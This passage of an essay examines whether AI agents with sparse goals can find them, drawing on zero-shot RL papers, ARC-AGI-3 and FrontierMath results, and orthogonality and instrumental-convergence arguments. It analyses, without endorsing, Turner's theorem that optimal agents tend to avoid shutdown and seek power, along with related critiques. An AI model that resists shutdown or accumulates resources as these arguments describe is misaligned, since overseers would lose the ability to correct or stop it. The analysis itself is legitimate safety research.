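Nakshbandi, An and Du study this blurring in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, a preprint from October 2026. They point out that in environments with sparse rewards, fewer than 1 per cent of transitions have a nonzero reward. The fit gives a weight to every feature, including those unrelated to the task, and some of these happen to correlate with the few rewarded samples. The resulting noise makes the goal stand out less from its surroundings.

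The remedy adds one line to an existing method, TD-JEPA. The line penalises the sum of the absolute values in each state's list of features, after scaling the list to a fixed Euclidean length. With 50 features, this sum ranges from about 7, when only one feature is active, to 50, when all are equally active. Because the length is fixed, the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking every value, so the penalty pushes it to describe each state with fewer features.

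The tests covered 65 tasks in 13 domains. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies learn to walk and run, the average return rose from 661 to 714. On OGBench, which includes mazes, puzzles and a robot arm, the success rate rose from 38.0 to 48.4 per cent. The gains varied widely:

| OGBench domain | TD-JEPA | With the penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 57.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 |
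| Large maze, joining shorter recorded routes | 40.6 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| Medium maze, exploratory data | 20.2 | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 15.6 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Moving one cube | 34.2 | 46.0 | 79.4 |
| Moving two cubes | 3.6 | 6.4 | 20.0 |

The penalty clearly helps in most of the mazes, but the agent still fails more than nine times in ten at moving two cubes. A sharper reward may not explain all the gains. With the penalty, the inferred reward tracked distance to the goal more closely in most domains. In the large maze, success rose by 13.4 points, but the improvement in tracking was not statistically significant. In the puzzle, the inferred reward barely tracked distance with or without the penalty, but distance may be a poor measure of progress there, so a sharper reward could still be helping.

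Nakshbandi and colleagues varied the number of labelled states from 10,000 up to the whole dataset, and the version with the penalty kept about the same advantage over the version without it. Chance correlations should fade as the sample grows, so the blurring probably comes mainly from the features themselves, and labelling more data can't remove it on its own.

Blurring matters for the wider argument because it changes the goal. The agent pursues the fitted reward, so an agent that settles anywhere in the right room is pursuing the goal it now has. An explicit planner given the original reward would not have this problem, though it would have to search.

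The method also works only if someone has already found the rare state. If the agent's recorded behaviour reaches it once in a million samples, 10,000 labels have a 99 per cent chance of including no reward. The best fit is then z = 0, which gives every action the same score.

Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, finds that existing zero-shot methods do badly when datasets are small or lack variety, because the agent overestimates the value of actions it has never seen. In one demonstration, he removed every leftward move from the data and asked for policies to reach two places. The standard agent reached neither, while a version trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar actions reached both.

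*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that the fitted weights can be systematically poor even when the agent has already learned a better policy for the task. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues adjust the weights after the initial fit, using an estimate of how often each policy would visit the recorded states, and report gains on all their benchmarks. Their correction gives no weight to states missing from the data. This keeps the agent from relying on guesses, but it also means the correction can't direct the agent to an unrecorded state that has a reward.

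### Games with unstated goals

Language models accept goals in words, so a user can give a trained model a goal it never practised. A commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that such models have a limited kind of orthogonality, meaning that they are good at pursuing any goal a person might plausibly have.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on turn-based games with no instructions or stated goals. The player sees what each action does to the board but gets no points for partial progress through a level. The player has to discover the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

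According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every environment. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A program's score depends on which levels it completes and how few actions it needs. The baseline was originally the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to luck, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before players could have known better.

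When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for those two models. The leading scores then rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (per cent) |
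|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

Part of the jump in September comes from a change in the test harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard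 harness used for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and old context was condensed. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach for official scores to keep comparisons between models fair.

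Memory could well make this much difference when feedback is sparse. A model that loses its reasoning after each action can repeat experiments or abandon a correct theory of the game, just as an agent on the twenty-position lock can repeat moves if it forgets which ones it has tried. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

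At its maximum setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. Its notes listed objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it invented for each game. In a different set-up that let it run code, it wrote search algorithms and simulations of the game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Astra had in effect built a planner with a world model, and it supplied the goal itself.

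These results are strong evidence that a sparse score doesn't prevent a generally competent agent from finding a goal. The games were no less sparse in November than in March. But they contain many clues, because their designers made sure ordinary people could solve them without instructions. ARC Prize acknowledges that the environments are deterministic and closed-ended, and that the benchmark doesn't represent real-world complexity. It's also unclear from the scores how much newer models gained from practising on similar games.

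Generality also still appears hard to achieve. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, where each puzzle comes with worked examples, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The gap fits Millidge's argument, though differences between harnesses may account for some of it.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Mathematics offers a test with fewer built-in clues. FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. Scoring is pass/fail, so a correct argument that the model fails to formalise gets no credit.

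This requirement can add a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

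Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The average cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. No single solution cost more than $1,384, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts.

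Astra also failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems. That is fewer than three attempts per problem on average, too few to show that Astra can't solve them. If Astra solved a problem one time in three, as it did with problems 548 and 571, three attempts would all fail about 30 per cent of the time.

Later results confirm that some of these problems could be solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. But the count doesn't give a success rate at a known cost. Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements of AI proofs often leave out the failed attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance.

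No correct proof of these conjectures was known, so Astra couldn't have trained on one, and its competence must have come from other mathematics. It could also test lemmas in Lean, run calculations, and consult an offline collection of 476,000 papers, all of which gave it guidance that the final score doesn't provide. On a few of these problems, its earlier learning helped it recognise useful steps, so it didn't have to rely on the final score alone. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, so a solution isn't necessarily evidence of major new ideas.

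### A goal in the prompt

Like the paid humans in the argument for the strong orthogonality thesis, general models are already competent when they receive the goal. But in these benchmarks the goal lasts for only one attempt. When a game ends or the $300 runs out, the next user can give the same model an unrelated task.

A builder could repeat the same instruction forever, and the model might then spend all its time on one theorem. It would still have whatever other tendencies its training produced, such as refusing certain requests or stopping when someone tells it to. An indifferent single-goal optimiser would value these only as a means to proving the theorem. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would sacrifice anything else for a proof or resist a change of goal, because the tasks don't give it a chance to do either.

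A zero-shot agent with fixed weights z is closer to the indifferent optimiser, because it has no instructions to interpret and ranks its actions by a single fitted reward. But it is competent only in the environment its data covers, and its features may represent a sparse goal imprecisely.

A builder could also put the goal in a program that calls a general model, much as an explicit planner can use a trained network only as a heuristic. Epoch AI's set-up partly works this way, since the agent continues until the checker accepts a proof or the attempt reaches its limits. But the model still chooses how to look for the proof, and the checker examines only the finished proof, so any other goals the model has can still affect how it works.

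## Do instrumental subgoals make up for an uninformative final goal?

A planner with a sparse objective may not know which states the objective rewards, but it can know that more computers, better information and more open options would help it reach almost any state. It can also usually measure its progress towards these instrumental subgoals. A planner that aims to prove a theorem, for example, can count its computers long before it has a proof. If such subgoals make up most of a long plan, the planner might need very little guidance from its objective.

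### The same work for different goals

The argument began as a defence of the orthogonality thesis. According to one objection, an agent that values resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than an agent that only wants to turn them into paperclips. The real world would then filter out the paperclip makers. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* gives Yudkowsky's reply, which breaks a plan for making paperclips into a chain of about 25 ever smaller subgoals:

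| Place in the chain | Subgoal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bring matter under the agent's control |
| 2 | Explore the universe to find matter |
| 3 | Build interstellar probes |
| 10 | Gather the materials for a probe in one place |
| 20 | Lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium |
| 25 | Move the left controller upward |

If the agent wanted to hoard matter instead of making paperclips, almost everything from the second row down would stay the same. Most of the thinking goes into how to build a probe or a factory.

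Each subgoal has an unstated condition that pursuing it must not undermine the goals above it. An agent that wants paperclips must gain control of matter in a way that leaves the matter usable for paperclips. Checking this takes some computation, but an agent that hoards matter has to make nearly the same checks, because badly laid rails would ruin its probes too. Neither agent needs to think about its final goal while laying most of the rails.

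Arbital compares this with chess. The best programs choose moves for their effect on the chance of winning, rather than having rival parts that each pursue a separate aim, such as protecting the queen whatever happens later. The main article on the orthogonality thesis applies the same reasoning to science. If an observer can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a capable agent can see it too, and it will study electromagnetism without any curiosity of its own.

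The extra checks might still use some resources. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has to make sure none of its own computations are sentient, and supposes that this takes 5 per cent more computing. The agent would still accept this, because a helper that needed less computing but hoarded resources and never returned them would be worse than useless. The 5 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

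This is a good argument that the final goal doesn't have to supply the details of a plan. But the planner still has to know how the last subgoal in the chain leads to a higher score. That's obvious for paperclips, since anyone who controls enough metal can bend it into them. A planner trying to prove an unproved theorem, however, could work out every detail of buying a larger computer and still not know which program to run on it.

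The argument also assumes that the agent keeps the unstated conditions in mind, which the maze agent that collected useless keys evidently didn't. The maze agent doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns an agent at least as good as a human at noticing such mistakes, but it shows that training won't necessarily produce such an agent.

### One end state or three

Suppose a planner comes to a fork. The left branch leads to end state A, and the right branch leads to a junction from which the planner can go to B, C or D. One of the four end states scores 1 and the others score 0, and the planner thinks each is equally likely to be the one that scores 1. The right branch is then the correct choice three times in four.

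Going to the junction helps the planner only if it has learned something about where the reward is by the time it gets there. Otherwise it has to guess among three end states, and its chance of success is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, the same as if it had gone left.

| What the planner learns after the fork | Chance of success on the left | Chance of success on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
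| Which end state scores | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |

Keeping options open is valuable only to a planner that expects to learn which one to take. A student who doesn't yet know what career she wants has a good reason to choose a broad degree, because she will probably find out. Someone guessing a password has no similar reason to keep options open, because nothing distinguishes the remaining guesses until one works.

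Counting options also helps only when some actions leave more options open than others. In the Chain, where one action ends the attempt and the other moves a step along, the correct action always keeps more end states within reach. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, all four actions keep the same number of leaves within reach, so counting them gives no reason to prefer any action.

### Turner's theorem

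Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of the result for the fork. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and leave the reward function open. They define the power of a state as the average value an agent can get from it, over a range of possible reward functions, if it acts perfectly:

```
Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]
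```

V\*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s under reward function R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and rearranging its scores among the states in every possible way. Suppose the four end states at the fork have the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. These scores can be assigned in 24 ways. The highest score falls on A in six of them, so going left is best in those six and going right is best in the other 18.

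Swapping the scores of A and B turns any arrangement that makes the left branch better into one that makes the right branch better, so at least as many arrangements favour the right as the left. The same proof works whenever the right branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, with the states relabelled, provided the agent can't reach either set of outcomes by another route.

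A sparse objective that scores in only one state is a special case. Rearranging its scores just moves the reward to another state. Options matter more for such objectives than for ordinary ones, as a calculation with 1,000 possible end states shows. The table gives the power of a state in the limit where the agent gives full weight to the distant future:

| End states still within reach | Every end state has a random score from 0 to 1 | One end state scores 1, the rest 0 |
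|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 |

If states are scored at random, having ten options is nearly as good as having a thousand, because one of the ten is probably quite good. But if only one state is rewarded, an agent that will know which state to choose is ten times as likely to succeed when it has ten times as many options.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually end up in many others, so staying on is better under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a policy that avoids the ghosts is best for most ways of scoring the game's states, including ways unrelated to its usual score. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources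 at the expense of others.

An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always better. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But going north is the best action for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

### Options that the agent can't find

The theorem is about optimal policies, which already take the best route to whatever the objective rewards. An agent with a sparse objective does not know that route. Turner and colleagues discuss this gap in an appendix. They point out that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win.

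They illustrate this with an agent that has 10^(10^10) actions available at every step. Half of the actions at the start lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon discover the two end states on the left and the fifth, but it will practically never discover the third or fourth.

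With random scores from 0 to 1, an optimal agent has more power in the right-hand state (3/4) than in the left-hand state (2/3). An agent that has explored only at random still has a power of 2/3 on the left, because it knows how to reach both end states there. It has less power on the right, only 1/2, because it knows how to reach just one end state there.

Such an agent leaves rare states out of its count. If a theorem's only proof can be reached through just two of those unimaginably many actions, the agent has no reason to go right. It may even have a reason to go left, where it has more control over outcomes that don't matter to it.

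### Advice to a planner, or a forecast about trained agents

Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Real tasks usually hide part of the world from the agent, and trained policies are rarely optimal. The theorem also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the scores, but some are more likely than others because designers try to choose good reward functions. In a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and study a wider range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random or learn from their environment.

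Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to forecasting an agent's behaviour by counting every rearrangement of its values equally. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Those rearrangements would matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorem doesn't model training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her, and he doubts that a slightly different upbringing would have reversed the two.

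This objection is strong against the forecast but weaker against the theorem as advice to a planner. A planner that doesn't know which end state scores is uncertain among the arrangements, even though its builder has fixed the objective. The equal count is then a reasonable starting point, as long as the planner has no evidence favouring some end states over others.

Another of Thorstad's objections also applies to the advice. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Accepting this conclusion would mean that giving agents access to a Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent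 would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that reply relies on judging which differences between states matter instead of counting states.

A planner with a sparse goal has the same difficulty. If it counts every state as an option, it will prefer the branch with the most states, even if those states are useless. A theorem prover, for example, could keep endless options open by staying in a part of mathematics where it can always add larger numbers. To avoid this, it needs information about which differences between states matter to the theorem, but counting options was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

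*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies a further limit. In many situations, the available options can't be ranked by any measure of power that would suit nearly every goal. For example, a prover might have to choose between buying computers and hiring mathematicians. Each choice makes some plans possible that the other doesn't, so the prover can't decide between them just by seeking power. The paper argues that power-seeking becomes easier to predict when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would include the other options.

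Thorstad also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. His point doesn't apply to an indifferent single-goal optimiser, which has no other values to hold it back. If someone managed to build one that could reason well about means, the argument for power-seeking would apply more strongly to it than to people or agents with mixed goals.

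### What resources can and can't buy

An agent has one computer and 30 days to guess a password. The computer makes a billion guesses a second. Each day, the agent can either guess or build more computers, and a day of building doubles the number it has. The best plan is to build for 28 days and guess for two (or build for 29 and guess for one, which gives the same number of guesses).

For at least 28 of the 30 days, the work would be the same if the agent wanted to predict the weather or find large prime numbers. So Yudkowsky's claim about how much of a plan depends on the final goal holds here too, even though the objective is as sparse as possible. How much the work helps depends on the length of the password:

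| Password | Chance of success without building | Chance of success after building |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random bits | 1 in 440 | Certain |
| 100 random bits | 1 in 490 trillion | 1 in 27 million |

Building more computers turns a nearly hopeless search for the 60-bit password into one that takes about 15 days. It also multiplies the agent's chance of finding the 100-bit password by 18 million, but the agent would still almost certainly fail. Trying every 100-bit password would take about 55 days, by which time the agent would have nine quadrillion computers.

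Each extra bit doubles the hardware needed but adds only one day of delay, as long as the number of computers can keep doubling. Growth in resources can therefore make a very sparse goal look merely slow to reach, until the agent runs out of matter or energy. The 512-bit hash is far beyond that limit.

An agent searching for a password, or for an input with a required hash, can use more computers only to make more guesses. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem can also use resources to find out which ideas are promising, through numerical experiments, libraries and colleagues. But these help only someone who can already judge what they mean for the theorem, and that judgment has to come from knowledge of mathematics, not from the general rule that resources are useful.

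### An agent that can't yet reason about means

Instrumental subgoals help an agent that can work out their consequences. A planner with a good world model can calculate that a thousand computers will make a thousand times as many guesses as one, and it can buy the computers even if it has never guessed a password correctly.

A learner that relies on reward can't identify useful subgoals before its first success. Its value estimates stay at 0 until then, so it rates owning a thousand computers no higher than owning one, even though the extra computers might make success more likely.

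Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from a finished agent, as does the comparison with paid humans. That agent may have learned why research is useful by pursuing goals that gave it more feedback, or a builder may have programmed that knowledge into an explicit planner. Training on the sparse goal alone provides no examples of research helping to achieve it.

A builder could try to make up for an uninformative final goal by rewarding the learner for keeping its options open. One measure of this is called empowerment. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about within a fixed number of steps. For the four end states, empowerment would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, at the junction on the right and 0 on the left. Using these values as a potential would make the right branch look better without changing which plan is best.

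The learner would then have to discover which states it can reach before it could estimate the number. Empowerment would also give Dreamland a very high score. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment can be the same for two states even when one gives the agent more control over the sequence of later events, and that it depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Rewarding empowerment could help a learner acquire general skills, much as novelty bonuses do, but it would not show the learner where the rare state is.

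### Would agents with simple goals lose a competition?

Critics of the strong orthogonality thesis argue that even a finished agent would have trouble keeping a narrow goal. One view, called obliqueness, holds that goals are not independent of intelligence, but that intelligent agents need not all converge on the same goals. Agents express their goals in concepts, and learning changes those concepts. An agent that discovers new physics has to decide what counts as a paperclip under its new model of the world, and its old goal may not determine the answer. A commenter on Arbital's main article asks whether a paperclip maximiser would revise its idea of a paperclip after learning that static electricity can hold papers together.

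This is a real difficulty for goals about physical objects, and it applies equally to graded and sparse ones. It is less serious for a formal theorem, because a proof checker will accept exactly the same strings however much physics the agent learns. Proving a theorem is therefore easier to keep fixed as a goal than making paperclips, though it is harder to make progress on.

A related argument from 2026 is about competition between agents. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating its goal into new concepts and checking its plans against it, which takes computing power. A rival that values intelligence or power for its own sake avoids this extra work, so it should win in the long run even if both agents can exist. On this argument, Yudkowsky's reply shows that a paperclip maker can do science without valuing it, but not that it would survive the competition.

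How much the penalty matters depends on whether it compounds. If the paperclip maker loses 5 per cent of its resources but grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 95 per cent of its rival's size. If it grows 5 per cent more slowly, it doubles its resources 19 times while the rival doubles 20 times, and ends up half as large. After the rival has doubled 100 times, the paperclip maker is 32 times smaller. Supporters of the argument haven't measured the penalty or shown which case applies.

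Defenders reply that the orthogonality thesis is about which agent designs are possible, not which agents win a competition. Arbital presents it this way and leaves open what people will want to build. A builder who understands intelligence well could make an agent with a goal that is unlikely to emerge from a struggle for survival, especially where the agent has no rivals. An agent might also win once and then prevent any rivals from appearing. Critics answer that holding such a position forever would take a great deal of intelligence. This is plausible, but an agent can use intelligence for that purpose without valuing it for its own sake.

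The reply protects the thesis, though anyone forecasting the future would still want to know which agents survive. But even if the selection argument is right, the winning agent would want more intelligence or power, and it could be as indifferent to people as a paperclip maker. Its goal would also be graded, since it could measure each gain in capability.

Christiano's doubts, in the comments on Arbital's article, are about efficiency. He suggests that some of a large agent's internal processes may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal, and that suppressing them might take constant effort. A system with simple values, such as one whose only goals are to reproduce and expand its influence, might save some of that effort by letting competition reshape its internal character. He also suggests that an agent might have to use a fixed share of its resources to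 take methods that naturally optimise its sensory input and redirect them towards goals in the outside world.

In Christiano's model of a race between two projects, a 5 per cent handicap makes little difference, but the disadvantage grows if luck averages out over time. If each project's productivity were the average of 100 independent stages, the weaker project's chance of winning would fall from about 48 per cent to about 30 per cent. Christiano still doesn't think orthogonality is unlikely, and he would call the thesis "very likely" if an efficiency of 50 per cent were enough to count, though he considers 99 per cent confidence far too high.

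One of Christiano's suggestions conflicts with the idea that simple goals put an agent at a special disadvantage. If an agent's smaller parts need to know something about its goal to serve it, an agent with a complex goal has to store and communicate more information than one with a simple goal. He therefore thinks orthogonality is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. By the same reasoning, a goal that fits on one line, such as proving a particular theorem, would be among the easiest for a large agent to store and communicate, even if it doesn't help the agent find the proof.
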